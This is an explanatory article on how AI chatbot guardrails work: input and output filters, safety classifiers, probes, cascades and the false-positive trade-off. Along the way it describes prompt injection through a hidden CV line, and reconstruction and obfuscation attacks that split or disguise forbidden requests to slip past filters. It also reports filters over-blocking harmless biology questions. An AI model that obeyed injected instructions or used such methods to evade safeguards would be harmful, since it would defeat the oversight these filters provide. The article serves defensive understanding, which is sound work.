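# Guardrails on AI chatbots: how content filters work, how they are changed, and how well they withstand determined users

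## What are the guardrails on a chatbot made of?

A guardrail on an AI chatbot is any measure that keeps the chatbot from giving content its provider or operator forbids. A provider is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains a model and offers it to others. An operator is a business or public body that builds its own chatbot on a provider's model. Some engineers use the word "guardrail" more narrowly. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reserves it for components separate from the model that filter the text entering or leaving it. The broad sense is more useful here because part of what stops harmful answers is inside the model.

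Every such chatbot runs on a language model, software that takes a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it and repeats. The model learns to do this by training on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, which contains fraud scripts, malware and weapons manuals as well as encyclopedias and recipes. The model can therefore continue either kind of text, and nothing in the prediction itself separates dangerous continuations from harmless ones. Providers and operators have to add that separation, and they use several layers because each one misses some cases.

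### One message, layer by layer

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services, is a good case to follow because its builders have published so much about it. Its operator is the Government Digital Service, part of the British government's technology department, and its provider is Anthropic, whose Claude models write the answers. It became available to users of the GOV.UK phone app in a quiet release in March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

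When a parent asks a chatbot about free childcare, the model also reads a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider or operator places before the user's messages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the instructions in GOV.UK Chat direct the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. Such instructions take little effort to write and shape every answer, but they are a weak barrier against someone who wants to get round them, because the model receives the instructions and the user's message as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it.

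The parent's question then goes through the input filters, the simplest of which uses no AI. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* describes the version on trial in October 2025, in which the software searches each question for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards, such as sixteen digits in a row. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. A separate check sends the question to a language model, which looks for attempts to trick the system or expose its hidden instructions and returns either pass or fail. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the Government Digital Service's documentation for its engineers, defines a guardrail as a check of this second kind, a further call to a language model that tests a piece of text against rules.

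A router also sorts the questions, using a language model to tell a greeting from a request for advice or a genuine question about government guidance. It then picks the kind of response from a fixed set. The service does not give advice, so it suggests another way forward to users who ask for it. The router is a convenience for users, but it also works as a guardrail, because any harmful or irrelevant question it diverts never gets a full answer.

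The childcare question passes, so the software searches its store of roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages for relevant passages and gives them to Claude, which composes an answer. At this point Claude's refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, comes into play. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, Cisco researcher Aman Priyanshu explains that developers usually show the model what it should not produce and use human feedback to reinforce refusals. This training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so its effects carry over into every product an operator builds with the model. Anthropic also trains Claude to discuss sensitive subjects with care and to tell such discussions from attempts to cause harm, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

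Before the parent sees any of the answer, another call to a language model checks the finished text against a numbered list of rules. The forbidden categories include personal information, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The model returns "False" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" with the numbers of the rules it broke. The operator added this check after red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to break a system to find its weaknesses. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) reports that the testers exposed problems the engineers did not believe they could solve by rewriting the prompt. The engineers considered making a separate call for each rule, which would have been more transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive. They chose a single call for all the rules, partly because they had a pilot to launch, and accepted the risk that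 such a complicated prompt might fail. The first version used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The service has since moved to Claude and still checks a whole set of rules at once.

Output filters also slow down answers. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer in its operator's testing, though the filter accounts for only part of that time. Users liked a version that displayed each answer as the model wrote it, but the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) warns that this would require redesigning some of the guardrails. A filter that judges complete answers cannot approve one that is still being written.

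### When a filter fires

If the answer had broken a rule, the parent would have received a refusal instead, which is the traditional outcome. In the 2024 design, the chatbot showed a general message that the answer had triggered a guardrail, without naming the rule.

Providers have lately added a softer guardrail called fallback, which hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic built this into Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Safety classifiers, separate models that score text as allowed or forbidden, check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. When a classifier flags a request, a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus line answers. The reasoning is that a weaker model can still help with most legitimate questions while offering much less to somebody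 planning an attack. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

When the chatbot switches models, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model wrote the reply, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files and web search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block.

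Anthropic sells the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, to a limited group of approved organisations. It kept this arrangement for the two models' successors, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). On the subjects these safeguards cover, much of the difference between the public product and the one for vetted specialists therefore lies in the filters around the model.

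### After the conversation

Monitoring supplements the filters. The operator of GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, and its staff have an internal application that highlights malicious use. Users sign in, which links each person's questions together, and the operator may use the data to investigate dangerous behaviour, according to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*. As a last resort, staff with the right permission can shut the chatbot down from an administration page by following the Government Digital Service's *Turning GOV.UK Chat off*.

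Analysing messages together can reveal misuse that no single message shows, because someone can split a forbidden task into questions that each look innocent or spread it over several accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to look for cyber misuse and automated influence campaigns. Depending on what it finds, it may warn the account holder or close the account. This monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it makes later ones harder to get.

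### Who controls which layer

The provider controls refusal training, which sets the model's basic tendency to decline. It also writes the usage policy and runs any classifiers it attaches to its own service. The operator controls the system prompt, which it can rewrite after release, and its own input and output filters, logs and off switch. Britain's Government Digital Service, for example, does not train Claude. If Claude were too willing to discuss some subject, the service could change its instructions or filter the results, but the underlying tendency would remain.

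In practice the two sets of controls overlap. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt during the conversation. Fallback to another model is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but operators who connect their software directly to the model must set it up themselves. Until they do, their software receives a reply that stops, with a code giving the reason. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* advises these operators to plan for refusals and for retries on another model.

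Hosting also affects who can detect abuse. GOV.UK Chat runs Claude inside cloud accounts that the Government Digital Service controls, and as of October 2025 Anthropic had no access to the questions or answers, so the operator had to spot persistent abusers itself. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic now requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days, even when customers reach the model through another company's platform. It uses the data to detect attacks that extend over many requests.

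### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way for a user to prompt a chatbot so that forbidden content gets past its guardrails. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) stresses that jailbreaking is deliberate and that ordinary users are very unlikely to see harmful output by accident. Operators differ in what they forbid. The 2025 description of GOV.UK Chat treats any output outside the intended use as a jailbreak, so getting it to write a political speech would count, though the same speech might be unremarkable from a general-purpose chatbot.

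In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a language model to assess job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model does so, and the recruiter may never find out. David C attributes the problem to the design of language models, which have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it completely.

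IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct techniques, but notes that an injection can deliver a jailbreak. The defences also differ. David C recommends guarding against injection by limiting what the system can do after it reads untrusted text. GOV.UK Chat has little exposure to injection because it draws only on the government's own published pages. The discussion below covers jailbreaks, in which the untrusted text comes from the user.

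### The people a guardrail faces

Most users are curious or want to get something done, and have no interest in defeating a guardrail. They trigger one by accident, when an innocent question resembles a forbidden one.

Somebody in distress who writes about self-harm may be asking for material that a filter exists to block, but a flat refusal could leave them worse off. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, on when and how its models should respond, to avoid a complete refusal to engage. The company offers no measurements of how well this works.

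Casual rule-breakers try tricks they found online to see what happens. IBM describes hobbyists and hackers sharing prompts that work, so people can use a jailbreak without the skill to invent one. The two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat drew 508 jailbreak attempts among some 26,500 questions, and the operator reports that its guardrails stopped every one. That is encouraging, but the figure is the operator's own and would not include a successful attempt that both the filters and the reviewers missed. The operator's outside testers, including the government's AI Security Institute, found the system resilient overall but declined to guarantee that no attempt would succeed.

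Skilled attackers are the smallest group and the most worrying. They may want money from cyberattacks or help with a weapon, and they have the means to keep trying. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that such people know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, judged a defence by the effort needed to get through it, because many people give up if the effort is high enough. By that standard, a guardrail can be adequate against a hobbyist but not against a well-funded laboratory.

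### Two kinds of error

A filter can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or block a harmless request or answer (a false positive). A typical false positive is blocking a nuclear physics student whose search terms resemble a question about weapons. Making a given filter stricter generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Reducing both requires a filter that is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

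False positives weigh so heavily because harmless questions can far outnumber attacks. If each of the 508 attempted attacks on GOV.UK Chat was a single question, the service also received about 26,000 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly blocked 2% of those would have stopped about 520 harmless questions, more than the number of attacks.

The right balance between false positives and misses depends on how much harm a miss would do. In 2024, the engineers of GOV.UK Chat decided to watch the false-positive rate closely and tolerate some misses because the pilot was closed to the general public. Anthropic made the opposite choice for Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because a single miss in that field could be catastrophic.

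## How does a safety filter decide what to block?

A safety filter usually decides whether to block a piece of text by scoring it and comparing the score with a threshold. The oldest filters look for forbidden words. Later ones learn from labelled examples, and some recent ones read a written policy each time they run. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, among the best documented, are trained on examples generated from written rules, and their 2026 version also uses the internal computations of the chatbot it protects.

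### Word lists

A word list blocks any text that contains a forbidden string of letters. It costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can check why it blocked something. But it ignores meaning, so it blocks harmless text and misses harmful text. In 1996, residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet provider AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Misses are just as common, because a list cannot recognise a forbidden subject described in words that are not on it. Pattern matching still suits material with a fixed form, such as the payment card numbers that GOV.UK Chat rejects.

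### Classifiers with fixed categories

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a list. People label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The classifier never receives the policy as input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it has to infer the boundary from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones. Such classifiers can be accurate, quick and cheap, but changing the policy means retraining them.

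Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, brought this approach to conversations with language models. It is itself a language model that takes the text to judge and a list of harm categories, and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories violated. An operator can edit the list, but *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) places Llama Guard among the filters whose boundaries are still largely set by the categories they learned in training. Later versions of Llama Guard refined the categories and covered more languages.

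Safety filters are particularly weak against disguised requests. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a public set of 1,699 prompts, some of which hid a harmful purpose behind role play, fiction or a professional persona. The filter caught 78.7% of the undisguised harmful prompts but only 51.3% of the disguised ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the filter, training it further on 1,000 examples that each included a short analysis of the prompt's intent. The new version writes a similar analysis before classifying a prompt. It caught 92.1% of the disguised prompts, but it also blocked 142 of the 945 harmless prompts, up from 34. Part of the gain may therefore come from blocking more prompts overall rather than from recognizing harmful intent better.

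Some later filters have more adjustable settings. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which each request can specify the categories to check and a sensitivity between 0 and 1. A children's service and a security company could therefore use the same filter differently without retraining it. But choosing categories does not help an operator whose rule fits none of them.

### Filters that read the operator's policy

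In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that takes a policy in ordinary language and the text to judge. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The operator can revise the policy and run the filter again immediately. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, a category that no general-purpose harm filter is likely to include. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and it has versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It derives from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

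This flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, which counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, while the general-purpose model on which the larger one is based scored 32.5%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than one that reasons directly from a policy. The written reasoning helps developers find faults in a policy, but it is not a reliable record because it can include language that does not reflect the policy supplied.

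Even experienced teams struggle to turn a general aim, such as protecting teenagers, into a policy precise enough to apply consistently, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The company published ready-made policies on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, and advised developers to adapt them.

A filter can misapply even a clear policy if the policy's rules interact. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, which they generated with language models and checked partly by hand. Each tested model had to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke, typically about six out of 16 to 33. At the easiest level, the rules were independent. At the next, some rules waived or tightened others, and at the hardest, the policy relied on invented concepts that could not have been in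 any model's training data. The researchers also ran an easier version, in which they gave the model one rule at a time to judge, along with the relevant parts of the policy.

| Share of cases with exactly the right list of broken rules | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
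| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The scoring is stricter than most operators need, because a filter that blocks on any violation doesn't have to identify every rule broken. But the jump from 2.0% to 42.3% shows that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply many of these rules one at a time and fails mainly at combining them. A common error at the easiest level was to match words in the conversation without checking who had said them or whether the speaker was denying them. The results are a reason for operators to use short policies and separate checks instead of a single call like GOV.UK Chat's, though this takes more computing.

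Speed is the other difficulty, because a filter that reads a long policy and writes out its reasoning delays every message. Several designs from 2026 shorten or remove the reasoning. The French company Mistral AI released Shieldstral in August, with 3 billion parameters. The operator phrases the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The model computes a raw score for each of the two possible answers, and the software converts them into a probability:

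p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the raw scores. The verdict takes as long as producing one token. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that, to make a small model sensitive to the exact wording of the question, its developers wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one. Ponak and colleagues describe a similar model, PolicyLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat.

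Other designs keep some reasoning but limit it. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons about some policies and judges others directly. On policies supplied at the time of use, it scored 88.2, against 88.8 for a general-purpose model more than six times its size. *LPG* (2026) replaces most of the written reasoning with a few internal steps that are not put into words. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents that first picks the applicable policy from an editable tree and then judges the action against it, in 240 milliseconds on average. The filter does not have to handle every rule at once, but it chose the wrong branch in about 7% of test cases.

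### Constitutional Classifiers: rules turned into examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules, but Anthropic uses the rules to generate training examples for the filter. The finished filter can work quickly because it doesn't have to process the rules each time it checks text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which was designed to stop chatbots from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

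The filter's rules form a constitution, a list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The paper's constitution forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but permits explanations of school chemistry and household products. The list of permitted content is essential because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry could learn to treat the whole subject as dangerous.

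Next, a language model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second step removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and ask it to invent new attacks, including some spread over several messages. Finally, they add harmless requests from contractors to reduce false positives.

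These examples train two filters, both fine-tuned language models. The input filter reads the user's request. It is also trained to block users' attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, because an answer in code could get past the output filter. The output filter reads only the answer and scores it again after every token. If the score passes the threshold, the software stops the answer.

Scoring each token lets the user read the answer as the chatbot writes it. But it makes training harder, because each example has one label for the whole answer and the filter must judge unfinished text. The 2025 method trains the output filter to predict the final label from every possible beginning of the answer. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let pₜ be the filter's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training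 minimises

loss = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that is small when the estimate is close to the label and grows steeply when the estimate is confident and wrong. L_next is the standard penalty for predicting the next token badly. This term keeps the filter from drifting too far from the language model it started as, and λ sets its weight.

When the filter is in use, a single high score permanently ends the answer, so the filter should be trained on the highest score so far. But training becomes unstable if only the highest-scoring token affects it. Sharma and colleagues start with the score at each token and gradually shift to the highest score so far, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

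The system also has to stop an answer as soon as the filter flags it. In an early prototype, a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, and this briefly looked like a successful jailbreak of the classifier.

The prototype's filters were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The improved version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for both filters. Running the chatbot with these filters took 23.7% more computing power than running it without them. In automated tests, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

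### Reading the answer together with the request

The input and output filters left gaps because neither checked the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the chatbot assemble them. No fragment looks dangerous to the input filter. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the chatbot to answer in disguised terms, such as innocent names for dangerous chemicals. The answer looks harmless to the output filter, which doesn't check the request that explains those terms.

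Such disguises also make the chatbot's answers less accurate. On a test of advanced science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. It first checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of tokens alongside the request as the chatbot writes, so a disguised answer appears with the instructions for disguising it. The classifier can also detect reconstruction more easily, because the chatbot often reassembles the fragments in a way that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. It needed no new training, because the existing input classifier could do this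 job when the answer was added to its input.

The exchange classifier cut the rate of serious weaknesses found per red-teaming attempt by about half. It cannot detect a task that someone divides among separate conversations or accounts, so that is left to monitoring. It also cost 50% more to run than the pair of filters, because a Haiku-sized model now processed every answer instead of a smaller one.

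### Cascades

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a better one. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that, or 77%.

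The first stage can produce many false positives without users noticing, because a flagged exchange just goes to a second check. Misses are more serious because a harmful exchange that the first stage lets through never reaches the second. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

OpenAI's cascade has a different first stage. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out everything on the subject, harmful or not, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. Safety reasoning still takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches, according to OpenAI. The company tends to start with stricter policies and adjust them as it learns about the risks. Where delay matters, it sometimes runs the check while the conversation continues, and can still step in if it finds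 something unsafe.

By the same formula, reducing the compute used by the first stage could save more than having it pass on less traffic. If Anthropic's first stage had passed on 5% of traffic instead of 10%, total compute would have fallen only from 0.43 to 0.38, whereas a first stage that used no compute would have brought it down to 0.10.

### Probes

A linear probe makes the first stage almost free by reusing work that the chatbot has already done. To predict each token, a language model passes its text through dozens of layers of computation, and each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. These normally serve only to produce the next token. A probe reads them and estimates whether the exchange is harmful. It multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. The score at token t is

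zₜ = c · aₜ + b, and the estimated probability of harm is pₜ = σ(zₜ)

where aₜ is the list of activations at that token, c the list of coefficients and b a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so that a score of 0 becomes 50% and a large positive score approaches 100%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

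A score that depends on a single token is erratic, and one stray peak in a long harmless answer would be enough to stop it. During training the researchers therefore average the scores over a sliding window of the latest 16 tokens:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The average is high only when the signs of harm persist. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. When the probe is in use, a running average that gives the most recent tokens more weight replaces the window, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

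The probe faces the same difficulty as the 2025 output filter, since each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them goes on to a weapon. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. The solution is to weight each token by its own score:

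loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(mₜ)), with wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(mₛ/τ)

The bottom of the fraction adds up the same quantity over all tokens, so the weights sum to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The researchers set it to 1, so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore rate the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a conversation that stays harmless, any confident alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because one false alarm would end the answer. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks. Together they worked better than either alone, and better than the 2025 method of shifting to the highest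 score so far.

Google has put probes into public versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One cause is averaging scores over the whole prompt. If ten harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as if every token had scored −1. One of the paper's designs takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt, and another takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but at more than ten times the cost.

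Their cascade uses two thresholds. The filter passes prompts whose probe score is below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. When the filter sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. A cascade of this kind cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt.

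### Why a probe and a classifier do better together

In Anthropic's final design, the probe reads every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the verdict depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Averaging two scores helps only if they tend to be wrong about different exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their filters ranked the same attempted jailbreaks and found that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier therefore reduced successful attacks much more than combining two classifiers did. The researchers chose the weights using the same data they used to measure the result, which inflates the result somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

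A likely explanation is that the classifier uses only the text, while the probe uses the activations of the model writing the answer. If that model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may represent the meaning even when the wording hides it.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can influence a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. But Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probes, though they studied cyberattacks and applied the probes only to the user's prompts, not the model's answers.

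### What the 40-fold saving means

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final design uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier on its own, which used the most of any system they compared. It uses about 29 times less than their version of the older pair of filters.

| Design | Computing cost (pair of filters = 100) |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 |
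| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 |

Moving from the exchange classifier to the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3, so the cascade and all other changes together accounted for a factor of about 1.8. The probe then cut compute by a further factor of 8, from 0.43 to about 0.055. This agrees with the formula for cascades, since the first stage used almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic.

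These figures come from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning on 1 December 2025, during which the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic also says the system needs roughly 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4. This isn't directly comparable with the 23.7% figure for the 2025 version, which was measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model takes less computing to run than Opus 4, so the same filter would add a larger percentage to it.

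## What does a stricter filter cost ordinary users?

A safety filter blocks exchanges that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. Most users rarely notice, but biology students and security engineers notice far more often because their everyday questions resemble the ones the filter is meant to block.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

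Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges, 10 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones, or 9.5 on average. If the filter also blocks 0.38% of the harmless exchanges, it produces about 3,800 false positives, and only about 1 block in 400 is correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% brings the false positives down to about 500, but even then only about 1 block in 54 is correct. In general,

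share of blocks that are correct = h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the base rate (the share of exchanges that are harmful), r is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, and f is its false-positive rate. The base rate in this example is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 100 harmful exchanges in a million instead of 10, about 1 block in 6 would be correct at the lower false-positive rate.

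The two false-positive rates resemble figures for the two generations of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reported that the 2025 version refused 0.38% of real traffic. The 2026 version flagged 0.05%. Both figures include correct refusals, though these are probably a tiny part of the total. The new design explains only part of the improvement, since the older pair of filters refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

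Suppose that 10 in every million exchanges are harmful. Lowering a filter's threshold raises the share of these it catches from 95% to 99%, but also raises its false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. Per million exchanges, the filter would catch an average of 0.4 more harmful ones and block about 3,300 more harmless ones, or roughly 8,000 more false positives for each additional harmful exchange caught.

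Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, H the harm done by missing it and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the filter should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and the trade-off above is only just worth making. The harm from a miss (H) is very hard to estimate for something like a biological weapon. The harm from a false positive (C) is easier to reduce, and falling back to a weaker model reduces it. A company that uses fallback can therefore justify a lower threshold for blocking.

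### Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the model's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. This safety margin was wider than for Anthropic's earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

Cybersecurity requests are hard to sort because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Both a company securing its own software and someone planning to break into it look for weaknesses. A reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June, and the model returned around 1 July with a new classifier, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic then published the four categories of use that it trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish.

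| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
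| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, though the safety margin causes some false positives |

The line between the two middle categories depends partly on what other models can do. A vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find today becomes low-risk once ordinary tools can find it too.

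In the high-risk category, whether a request is legitimate or criminal often depends on facts outside the text. A bank may have hired the person asking for help breaking into its network, but a classifier cannot verify this. Blocking an authorised tester complies with the policy, so Anthropic does not count it as a false positive. The company's false-positive figures therefore leave out much of the disruption to security professionals' work.

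### Who ran into the filter

Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5 was that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This is not comparable with a rate per exchange, because a long session counts even if only one exchange is blocked. If each harmless exchange independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering the filter, about 5% of 100-exchange sessions would include at least one false positive. In practice, blocks cluster by subject, so some users are blocked repeatedly while others never are.

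The type of work makes a large difference. On Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026), which takes the figure from Anthropic's documentation.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, undated test published online, shows that blocking varied widely by subject. The testers gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable 5's filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection among giraffes. It also blocked 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

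The overall rate of 36% means little, because the testers deliberately chose several subjects close to the filter's targets. The samples are also small, so zero blocks out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%. But chance can hardly explain 15 blocks out of 15, and that result fits Anthropic's statement that it launched the model with almost all biology blocked. The testers conclude that the filter did not appear to distinguish introductory biology from research, perhaps because the company had set it to block nearly the whole subject.

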